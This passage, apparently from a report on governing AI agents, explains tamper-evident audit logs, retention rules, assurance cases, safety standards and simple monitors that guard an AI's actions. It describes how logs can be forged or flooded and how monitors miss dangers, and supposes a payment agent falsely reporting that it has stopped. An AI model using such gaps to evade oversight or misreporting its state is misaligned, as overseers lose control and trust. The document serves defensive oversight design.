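| 3 | 8 | 41 × 69 + 8 = 2,837 | 24 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment from 30 to 3 to make the override look trivial. A checker who recomputes the second hash gets 42, but the log has 69. If the forger replaces 69 with 42, the third hash should be 81, but the log has 24. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite every later entry too. The resulting log is consistent and ends in 81, so only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 24, can tell that it is false. An ordinary computer can rewrite a million entries in a few seconds, so a chain that never leaves the company's own server offers little protection against the people who run that server.

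The toy function has only 97 possible results, and a payment of 127 in the second entry would also give 69. To match a SHA-256 hash, a forger has no known method better than trying about 2²⁵⁶ texts, which no computer can do.

A hash protects only the fields that go into it. Microsoft's entry hash covers the agent, the action, the outcome and a few other fields, but leaves out the approver, the policy version and the fingerprint of the action's details. Someone could therefore replace one approver's name with another's and the chain would still pass every check. Microsoft warns against relying on the omitted fields to detect tampering and plans to cover them in version 1.1. Until then, a company could copy the approver's name into the general "data" field, which the hash covers. ACGP leaves the timestamp out of its chain, so the time also belongs inside the record itself.

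### Proving that one record belongs to a million

A regulator who asks about the coolant override needs proof that the record comes from the real log. With only a hash chain, the company would have to hand over every later entry, or at least its hash, so the regulator could recompute the chain to its end. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains.

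Take four records, A, B, C and D. To prove that C is among them, the company hands over C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The regulator hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the joint hash, and compares the answer with the root. Two hashes were enough for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more:

**number of hashes = log₂(number of records), rounded up**

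Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million records takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The regulator sees only the coolant record, not the other payments. The regulator also needs the root from somewhere other than the company's current files, because a company that rewrote the log could compute a matching root.

ACGP requires a hash chain under both of its profiles but lists Merkle proofs only for the Safety-Critical profile. Microsoft's audit specification has its own three levels and requires a hash chain and a Merkle tree only at the highest. However, the toolkit's Baseline conformance level already calls for a tamper-evident log.

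### What the hashes cannot show

If someone deletes the third entry from the toy log, the remaining two still pass every check, because nothing in a chain marks its end. To make such deletions detectable, the latest hash can be sent at regular intervals to someone outside the company, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. Comparing the log with that hash then shows whether any entry it covers is missing. The interval matters because, if hashes are sent hourly, an insider can still rewrite the past hour's entries. For overrides, the alert to the second approver and the security desk could include the latest hash, which would give them copies within seconds.

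Neither specification requires hashes to be lodged externally. ACGP permits companies to publish root hashes through an outside timestamping service. Microsoft's software includes a function for lodging hashes externally, but in the current preview it only marks the hash as held locally.

A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. ACGP's *Protocol Boundaries* warns that when software on the agent's side approves actions locally, a compromised copy can skip the checks and hide the events from the remote steward. Numbering the records helps only if the numbers come from the component that acts. If the payment service numbers each payment as it sends it, a gap in the log points to a missing record. Numbers that the log assigns on arrival have no gaps even when a record is missing. Microsoft's specification lists "sequential entry IDs" as a defence, but the IDs it defines are random.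 The best test is to compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor the company controls, such as a bank statement. If the statement has 312 payments and the log has 311, one payment is unaccounted for.

Some designs deliberately discard events so that logging doesn't slow the system down. Microsoft requires that logging never delay a governance decision. Events wait in a queue with 1,024 places by default, and when it is full the software discards the oldest. Suppose the storage stops accepting events for a minute while the payment fault produces 20 a second. The software would discard the first 176 of the 1,200 events, which would show how the fault began. The limit on the queue keeps the computer from running out of memory, and Microsoft presents it as a defence against attackers who flood the log, but an attacker could also use a flood to push an incriminating event out of the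 queue.

A hash does not make an entry true. If a forged invoice fools the agent, the chain will preserve the mistake. In ACGP, the agent's side writes the record of its own action, including its reasoning. Agents in GT-3 and above must also sign that record, which proves who sent it but not that it is accurate. Important values should therefore come from the equipment or service concerned, such as the coolant level from the gauge, and the amount and account number from the payment service.

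### Writing the record before the action

It is safer for the payment service to record the intended payment, wait until the storage confirms the record, make the payment, and then record the outcome. If the service crashes before recording the outcome, a reviewer can see the intended payment and ask the bank what happened. If the service paid before writing anything, a crash between the two steps would leave a payment with no record. Waiting for the storage typically takes a few thousandths of a second, a negligible delay for a payment.

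An audit system also needs a plan for when the log is down. ACGP describes a write-ahead log as a backup for its Safety-Critical profile and makes it optional under Standard. If the software can't reach the main storage, it saves records in order to a durable buffer and keeps retrying until the main storage accepts them. As the buffer fills, the software slows new records down instead of discarding old ones. ACGP's sample settings give the buffer 512 megabytes, which holds about 260,000 records at two kilobytes each. That is enough for seven months of normal work if the payment agent makes 300 payments a day and each produces four records. In the fast payment fault, at 20 records a second, the buffer would fill in a little over three and a half hours.

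When the buffer fails too, the right response depends on the action. A large payment to a supplier can wait, so the payment service should refuse it. The kill switch must work regardless, and the operator should write down the time by hand, because a missing record does less harm than 300 more misdirected payments a minute. For the coolant override, the record is the main remaining safeguard, so the company could require that it be made in at least one other place, such as the security desk's recorded phone line. Without such an exception, anyone who could crash the log could also cut off the plant's coolant.

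### How long to keep records

Requirements differ widely in what they cover and how long the records must last:

| Rule | What it records | How long |
|---|---|---|
| ACGP, Standard | Agents' actions and evaluations; interventions | 90 days; 1 year for interventions |
| ACGP, Safety-Critical | The same | 7 years |
| Microsoft's audit specification | Governance decisions and events | 90 days by default |
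| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least 6 months |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US medicines) | Who created, changed or deleted a record, and when | As long as the record itself |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated driving) | When the system or the driver was in control | Set by national law |
| US train event recorders | Speed, throttle, brakes and similar data | Last 48 hours; 1 year after an accident |

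Ninety days is too short a retention period for payment records. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024, from a worldwide survey of its members, that a typical workplace fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. By then, the records of how it started would have been deleted. Storage is not an obstacle, since seven years of the payment agent's log, at 1,200 two-kilobyte records a day, comes to about six gigabytes.

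Reviewers also need the documents that old records refer to. A reference to "Payment rules 31" is useless if the company has deleted version 31. ACGP keeps versions of its policy files for two years under Standard and indefinitely under Safety-Critical. The model is harder to keep because its provider may retire it, and then nobody can rerun the decision.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. Remote biometric identification needs two people to confirm a match, and VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists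 the minimum its logs must contain: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced the match, and the identity of the people who verified it. This is the closest the Act comes to defining a record of dual approval, but it leaves out what each person saw and whether they checked separately. Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against tampering.

Standards are supposed to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard on AI system logging. Its December 2025 version, as summarised by the German engineering association VDE, calls for log entries during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries include times, component identifiers, users' identities where privacy permits and, for errors, what failed and what the system did next. The draft prescribes no fixed format, so two companies could both comply and still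 be unable to read each other's logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had only gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the German edition as planned.

Older rules are more precise about some fields. Part 11, which the US Food and Drug Administration has applied to electronic records since 1997, requires computer-generated, timestamped audit trails in which changes must not obscure earlier entries. A signed record must also show what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. If two people approved an AI agent's payment, the record would then show which one checked the invoice and which one only confirmed that the first had checked it.

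UN Regulation 157 governs cars that can keep their lane without the driver's attention. It requires a recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, with the reason, the date, the time to within a second and the software version. According to a note in the regulation, 2,500 such entries correspond to about six months of use. The recorder needs no video, because its main purpose is to show whether the driver or the system was in control. A log of handovers between an AI agent and a plant's operators could be just as short.

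An American locomotive's event recorder keeps only the last 48 hours of data, in memory built to survive a crash. After a reportable accident, the railway must preserve the data for a year, including an original or exact copy that nobody uses for analysis. The company with the payment agent could combine the two approaches by keeping detailed data, such as the agent's full reasoning, for a few weeks and preserving it for longer whenever someone uses an override or stops the agent. The alert ensures that the reviewer learns of an override before the detailed data expires, but a fraud could go unnoticed until after the data is gone.

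### Personal data in a record nobody may change

The coolant record includes the night manager's name, and other payment records include the names of suppliers and customers. European data protection law lets people ask for their data to be erased and forbids keeping it longer than necessary. A company may refuse erasure if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. But a company that keeps everything for seven years because a voluntary protocol requires it has a weak argument for keeping customers' names.

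ACGP proposes a way for a company to erase a record's content without breaking the hash chain. The software encrypts each record and computes the hash from the encrypted version. To erase the record, the company destroys the encryption key and adds a note with the time and the reason. The text becomes unreadable, but the encrypted bytes haven't changed, so every hash still matches. Safety-Critical requires support for this method, and an implementation under Standard that lacks it must not claim to comply with the EU's data protection regulation.

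Erasing personal data by destroying its encryption key requires a separate key for each person. Otherwise, erasing one customer's data would make everyone's records unreadable. The company also has to destroy every backup of the key. Regulators may differ on whether this legally counts as erasure, because the encrypted text still exists and a surviving copy of the key could decrypt it.

The greater danger for an audit trail is that erasure becomes a way to hide misconduct. Under ACGP, auditors are instructed to accept entries whose key no longer exists, so an insider who can destroy keys can make an entry unreadable and attach a plausible reason. Destroying a key is irreversible and removes a safeguard, so it should require two approvers, neither of whom is named in the record being erased. ACGP also sets a default limit of 90 days for personal data in agents' records. If a company applied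 that limit to overrides too, the night manager's name would disappear after three months from a record kept for seven years. A better approach is to split the record, with customers' details under keys that expire early, and the approver's staff number, the authority and the action under a key that lasts the full period.

### Who should hold the log

People should not be able to change the log that records their own actions. In the British Post Office scandal, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches, many on the evidence of shortfalls recorded by the Horizon accounting system. A High Court judge found in 2019 that Fujitsu, which supplied the system, had been able to alter branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. The branches had no independent copy of their accounts to prove it.

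Microsoft bars agents from writing directly to the log's storage and restricts the files to the account that owns them. This protects the log from the agents but not from whoever administers that account. ACGP gives auditors read-only access, though its "super admin" may perform all operations. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the log in a separate account run by the security team, on storage that blocks deletion until the retention period ends. It can also send the hashes to its auditor, who can then detect changes without holding anyone's personal data. If a dispute with the company itself seems likely, as it was for the branches, the other side needs its own copy of the records that concern it.

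For most agents, no single organisation has the complete record. The company holds the approvals, the model's provider holds its record of the requests, and the bank holds the payment records. Under Article 19, a provider has to keep only the logs under its control. The company should therefore specify in its contracts how long each party keeps its records, and make sure that they all use the same reference number and accurate clocks. By default, ACGP accepts messages whose timestamps are up to five minutes off. In the fast payment fault, 1,500 payments go out in five minutes, so an investigator who ordered those events by time alone could easily put the alarm before the fault.

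## The evidence assessors require before accepting a safety-critical claim

Suppose the company's engineers claim that the agent's stop command takes effect within two seconds. Pressing the button in front of an assessor and showing the payments stop would prove only that the command worked once, under light load. An assessor in aviation or nuclear power would also ask why the limit is two seconds, which software enforces it, who checked that software, and whether the claim will still hold after the next update. Engineers collect the answers in an assurance case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that leads step by step from the evidence to one overall claim.

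### From a hazard to a requirement

The case starts with the hazard analysis. In HAZOP, a common method, a team asks what would happen if each signal in the system were late, wrong or absent. If the stop command is late, the agent keeps making five payments a second. If it is wrong, it may stop a different agent, and if it is absent, nothing stops. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts for AI, such as "is a lie". That prompt might lead the team to a failure they would otherwise miss, in which the payment agent reports that it has stopped while one of its helpers is still paying.

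The two-second limit should be based on how much harm a delay would cause. At five payments a second and 1,000 dollars a payment, each second between the order and its effect costs 5,000 dollars. A company willing to lose 10,000 dollars at this stage can allow two seconds. For the reactor, the limit would depend on how quickly the reaction runs away once the temperature passes the alarm point. If the engineers can't explain why they chose two seconds instead of ten, the assessor has no reason to think meeting the limit keeps anyone safe.

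"Takes effect" is too vague to test. A requirement should describe a change in the world outside the software, such as "Within two seconds of an authorised operator pressing stop, the payment gateway stops sending payments from the agent or any helper." This assumes that every payment passes through the gateway, which would be false if the agent or a helper could use a stray bank credential to pay directly. Bloomfield and Rushby think such assumptions about a system's surroundings are often the hardest part of the process to get right, so the assessor will want them written down.

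### Design, code and tests

The designers then divide the two seconds. They might allow 0.3 seconds for the command to reach the gateway, 0.2 seconds to check the operator's authority and block the agent, and 1 second of waiting before the system resends a lost command. That leaves half a second.

As the programmers write the code, they link each requirement to its design, code and tests. Following these links in both directions exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Knight Capital's losses came from such code, an old function that nobody had removed from its servers. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "innocuity" for the duty to show that such code does no unacceptable harm.

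Testers derive the tests from the requirement, not the code. For the stop command, the tests would include a lost message, a forged command, a gateway at full load and an agent with fifty helpers. The testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. For example, the gateway might be required to stop the agent if someone with a valid login presses the button, or if spending passes a limit. If the programmer types "or" instead of "and" between the login and button conditions, logging in or pressing the button without a login also stops the agent.

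| Test | Button pressed | Valid login | Limit passed | Should it stop? | Does the faulty code stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for decision coverage, but the faulty code passes both tests. Aircraft software at the strictest assurance level needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Testers must therefore add cases like 3 and 4, which expose the mistake.

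Coverage can't detect missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the spending limit, tests 1, 3 and 4 would fully cover the remaining code, and only test 5, which is based on the requirement, would reveal the omission.

Assessors also ask whether the tools used to build and test the system are reliable. If the program that times the stop starts its clock when the gateway receives the command, instead of when the operator presses the button, it leaves out the delay in between and a slow system can pass. DO-330, a companion to the aviation guidance DO-178C, covers how developers show that a tool is fit for its purpose when they rely on its output without checking it. A tool that writes part of the product must meet stricter requirements than one that can only miss an error, because the first can introduce a fault into the aircraft.

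Change control protects the claim after it is accepted. If an engineer lengthens the wait before resending from one second to three to reduce network traffic, the links between requirements and settings show that the two-second requirement depends on that wait. The change therefore needs a review and new timing tests. Without the links, the change would look like routine maintenance.

Once the agent is running, the company can watch for early signs of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which track whether the smaller claims supporting the main one still hold. If a self-driving car is meant to stay a metre away from pedestrians, repeated breaches would reveal a problem before the car hit anyone. For the stop command, the company could time a monthly drill and investigate any stop that took more than 1.5 seconds.

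### How the demands rise with the level

Under DO-178C, the amount of work depends on the software level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of those, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |

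Published counts of the DO-178C objectives that need independence differ. Rapita Systems gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, three more at each level than the counts of 30, 18, 5 and 2 given elsewhere, which suggests a different way of counting the same list. According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, applicants who use DO-178C should satisfy every objective for their level and produce the records that show it. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 of the 71 objectives as verification.

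In DO-178C, most of the extra objectives are added between levels D and C. From C to A the total rises by only nine, but the number of independent checks rises from five to 30. The most critical software therefore goes through many of the same steps as level C software, but someone other than the author has to check the results far more often. That person may be a close colleague of the author.

IEC 61508 requires the final safety assessors to be more independent as the SIL rises. At SIL 1, one independent person is enough, provided they took no part in the work and have no direct responsibility for it. At SIL 4, the assessors must come from an independent organisation with its own management and resources. The requirements for SIL 2 and SIL 3 fall between these, with more independence required when the design is complex or new, or when the developers lack experience with similar systems.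 A company claiming SIL 3 for an AI agent's stop path should therefore expect to need an outside organisation.

The documentation expected for medical software depends on the harm a failure could do, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, treat safeguards differently. The FDA asks makers of device software for either basic or enhanced documentation. It asks for enhanced documentation, which includes the detailed software design and test reports for individual parts, if a flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury before the maker adds any safeguards. IEC 62304 has three classes: A when no injury is possible, B for non-serious injury and C for death or serious injury. Makers can take account of safeguards outside the software when they assign a class.

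If an AI agent set a patient's infusion rate, the FDA would expect enhanced documentation even if the pump had a mechanical limit on the dose. This keeps a maker from avoiding scrutiny by pointing to a safeguard that may not work. Under IEC 62304, a reliable limit could put the software in a lower safety class, which gives makers a reason to build one. For AI agents, the lower class seems justified only if someone independent has tested the safeguard first.

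NASA's software requirement SWE-134 lists design features for safety-critical code. No single software event or action may start an identified hazard, and the software must respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent the hazardous event. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override a safety-critical function. This protects against a slip of the hand but not against a dishonest operator, since one person may take both actions. For the reactor, the rule against single events means that no one command from the agent could raise the temperature to a dangerous level. An assessor can check this by looking for such a command in the design, without estimating how often it might occur.

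### What nuclear regulators accept from testing

Regulators and technical bodies from several countries, including Britain, Germany and Sweden, publish a common position on licensing safety-critical software for nuclear reactors. It advises extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which is where SIL 4 begins. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for evidence of a high-quality development process and, separately, for independent checks on the finished product, which can include statistical testing.

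Statistical testing uses the same kind of random, realistic trials as the SIL 3 test of a kill switch. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, testing the stop gateway would take about three weeks. For the two-second claim, the load, the number of helpers and the state of the network should vary between trials, and a trial should count as a success only if the payments stopped in time.

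Evidence about the design and evidence from testing strengthen each other. Testing alone supports only a short forecast of failure-free operation. But Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if examining the design has already made assessors 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as the test lasted. A failure-free test of 1,000 hours would then support a forecast of about 10,000 hours, or a little over a year.

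They describe how a manufacturer can extend the claim in stages, with each year of safe operation supporting the next. Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that, but argue that the method is sound when strong evidence about the design comes first, because the risk is then tolerable from the start and falls from there. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so it is much better suited to a small stop gateway that rarely changes than to an agent whose model changes every few months.

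### Why learned models strain the process

The company can require the agent's model to refuse fraudulent invoices, but no list of rules captures every fraudulent invoice, so the company uses a trained model, with thousands of examples in place of a complete written requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators then have to assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software, and developers have to find the model's limits. In aviation, the data may include few examples of rare weather or unusual equipment failures.

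Structural coverage is also much less useful for a neural network. The network does much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test may exercise almost every line of its code. Its behavior depends on millions or billions of weights, and engineers can't link any individual weight to a requirement. A tester could count how many artificial neurons the tests activate, but a high count wouldn't show that the model decides correctly.

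Bloomfield and Rushby cite research in which alterations to an image too small for people to see changed a classifier's answer, and small stickers made classifiers misread traffic signs. Methods that guarantee stable answers so far work only for relatively simple systems. They add that even guaranteed stability would not be enough, because a model's answers can be both stable and wrong.

Updates cause the most practical difficulty. When an engineer changes the gateway's resend delay, the links show which tests to repeat. But when the provider replaces the model, any behaviour may change, so the company can't safely repeat only some of the old tests. If the provider updates the model without notice, the company may not know that its evidence is out of date.

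### New standards, mostly unfinished

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects against equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A kill switch for an agent belongs to the second. TR 5469 describes methods and risk factors but contains no requirements.

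Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three situations, to be used with existing functional safety standards, according to the DIN project page. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the document considers how security threats can affect safety, which matters for an agent that reads strangers' emails. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and it has further stages to go through before publication.

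Aviation has been working on the problem for longer. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. It first wrote SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyses why developers can't rely on the existing standards for AI. Its main product will be a single standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A draft opened for public comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

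ED-324 was not published in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among the standards under development, and the working group's page gives a target of 31 December 2026. A separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. Developers commonly train agents partly in this way, so the first edition of ED-324 may leave open the questions that matter most for them.

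EASA is writing rules alongside the standard. It invited comments on the third issue of its AI concept paper until 12 August 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the new issue extends to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, the most autonomous of EASA's three levels. In September, EASA had yet to reply to public comments on its first proposed AI rule. A second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, is to follow.

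Until these documents are finished, a company that wants to use a learned model in a safety function has to persuade its assessor case by case. A conventional stop gateway doesn't need case-by-case arguments because the older standards already apply to it.

### A simple monitor in front of the AI

Designers therefore often base the safety claim on a separate, simpler component. The AI proposes actions, a monitor checks each one against fixed rules, and if an action fails the check, a stop path blocks it or moves the system to a safe state. Assessors can examine the monitor and the stop path by the usual methods, without relying on the AI for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft that endorses this arrangement. An AI may fly the aircraft in any way inside a permitted block of airspace, while a conventional navigation system monitors the boundary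 and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft crosses it.

The monitor has to recognise the danger. If it recognises a share c of dangerous events, and the stop path fails with probability p when the monitor calls on it, then:

**chance that the protection fails = (1 − c) + c × p**

The stop path fails once in 2,000 demands, well inside the SIL 3 band, in every row of this table except the last, where it never fails.

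| Dangerous events recognised | Stop path fails | Protection fails | Equivalent band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | SIL 3 |
| 99.9% | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | SIL 2 |
| 95% | 0.0005 | 0.0505 | SIL 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |

A monitor that misses one dangerous event in 20 limits the company to SIL 1, however good the stop path is. The assessor should therefore spend at least as much time on the evidence for the monitor's detection rate as on the two-second claim.

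Some dangers are easy for a monitor to recognise. A payment gateway has the exact amount and account number, and a temperature sensor with a spare gives a reactor's monitor a reliable reading. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine takes judgement, so a monitor that does it probably needs its own learned model, with the same difficulties as the model it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby call systems of the first kind "assuredly guarded". They class self-driving cars as "unassuredly guarded" because a guard that checks the car's actions still has to detect what is on the road.

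In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unidentified object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing the classification, so it never correctly predicted where she was heading. Even a perfect emergency brake would not have helped, because the software had not detected the need to use it.

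Simple guards can also be too crude. An emergency brake that responds only to obstacles straight ahead won't prevent collisions from the side, and one that is too sensitive stops the car for no reason. The main system also has to allow for the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a car may have to avoid a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brake. Likewise, an agent that pays all its suppliers on the last day of the month might have to spread the payments out to stay below the tripwire.

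A second monitor, like a second approver, helps less than multiplying the two failure probabilities would suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that two monitors fail independently, because some situations are hard to interpret and both may fail on them.

Sometimes the company can change the task so that a simple monitor is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception on a public road but not on its own closed track. For the payment agent, the company could keep a list of approved accounts that only people can change. The gateway could then check the list and block payments to any other account without judging whether the invoice is genuine. Fraud by an approved supplier would still get through, so the company would keep its spending limits.

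### What ACGP's conformance tests prove

To claim conformance with ACGP, a product must pass all of its "test vectors", which are fixed inputs paired with expected outputs. In the test where a leaked secret halts a GT-3 agent, the input already states that the tripwire has fired. Passing shows that the software returns "halt" when a tripwire has fired. The test doesn't check whether the tripwire would detect a real secret or whether the agent stops.

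The same applies to the two-second claim. ACGP's closest figure is a target of at most 200 milliseconds for the steward to judge an action by a GT-3 agent. This excludes the operator's command, the time messages spend on the network and the gateway's response. The performance data that ACGP requires products to export include the number of actions the steward allowed, blocked or halted, but not the number of dangerous actions it allowed, which an assessor would need to estimate c.

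ACGP's uptime target for the Safety-Critical profile doesn't measure whether decisions are correct either, only whether the system is available. A steward that approved every action would easily meet it. That profile halts the agent when it can't reach its stewards, so an outage mostly means lost business for the company.

Developers may run the tests themselves or have a third party do it, and can make the same claim either way. ACGP's sample report covers 87 tests and is valid for a year. If someone finds a required feature missing or faulty, the company has 30 days to fix it or give up the claim, but a core safety violation suspends the claim immediately. Patch releases, the smallest kind of version change, don't require re-certification. ACGP doesn't specify whether this means patches to the protocol or to the company's own software, where a one-line patch could disable the stop.

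The 100 per cent rule also depends on correct tests. If the official test file repeats the arithmetic error in ACGP's printed example, a product that calculates the quality score correctly will fail.

The tests are still useful because they can show that two products interpret the same message in the same way, which matters when one company's agent works under another company's steward. An assessor could accept them as evidence for the link between tripwire and command, but would need separate evidence on detection and on the stop itself.

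### Claims that lapse when the system changes

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a Profile that is closer to an assurance case. Each Profile covers one deployment, including its model version, tools, credentials and owner, and states that the agent works reliably within a defined boundary. The boundary specifies how independently the agent acts, what setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

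The evidence behind each part has one of three levels. For the two-second stop, they would look like this:

| Level | What happens | What the company could say about the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Software compiles the company's documents and settings, and a named owner signs; nobody runs the agent | Our design allows two seconds |
| 2, validated | The company runs tests in its own environment | It stopped within two seconds in our tests |
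| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests and signs a report | It stopped within two seconds in their tests |

Even level 1 can reveal problems. If a policy allows the agent only to read customer records, but its credential also lets it change them, the Profile records the conflict.

The Profile's overall level is the lowest level among its four parts. If an outside assessor has verified the payment agent's permitted actions and its controls, but the company tested the other two parts itself, the Profile is level 2. Certain minimum results, called floors, are also compulsory, and failing one blocks the Profile however well the agent does its job. Both rules follow the non-compensatory approach that Zabolotnii recommends for safety conditions.

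Hsu and colleagues would also check whether human approvers actually review the requests. If the logs show that approvers accept everything by reflex, the Profile has to describe the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The company can test this by planting faulty requests, as it could when testing two approvers.

A Profile expires after a set period. Some changes void it earlier, including a new kind of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and any change of model that could alter the behaviour the tests covered. Many banks build agents on a shared internal platform, which can have its own Profile. If the platform breaks its promised limits, every Profile that relies on it becomes void too. These rules are much stricter than a certificate that simply runs for a year, and probably expensive for a company whose provider changes models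 often.

The draft leaves the number of trials and the pass marks, including the maximum failure rate, to each agent's test plan. Twenty stops in a row without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the stop fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. Supporting a figure of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000. A company that ran 20 trials and one that ran 3,000 could both truthfully report that they found no critical failure under the conditions they tested. A bank or regulator relying on these reports should ask for the number of trials before comparing them.

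Nobody yet requires American banks to produce this kind of evidence. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk management, according to Hsu and colleagues, who offer the Profile partly to fill that gap. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises national banks. The Profile is still a proposal, and its sponsor, the non-profit MLCommons, has not yet shown that assessors working separately would reach the same verdict on the same agent.

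Voiding a document does not by itself restrain the agent. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent automatically lose authority when the evidence behind that authority no longer applies. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. A signed, unexpired report that the stop took 1.4 seconds may be valid, but if the testers had the agent making one payment a minute, the report doesn't apply to an agent making five a second.

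In Shajari's example, a trading agent has passed its tests under normal market conditions. When the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer apply, even though the agent has not changed, so the system lowers the agent's trading limits or requires a person's approval. Orders that the system approved earlier may still be waiting in a queue, so each approval has a version number, and the component that sends the orders rejects any whose approval number is out of date. The payment gateway could do the same with payments that two people approved before the provider replaced the agent's model.

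Shajari tested the design only in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker, and doesn't claim that it prevents harm in general. The design also relies on people to declare in advance which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody recorded that the stop test assumed one payment a minute, the agent would keep its full authority even as it made payments faster.
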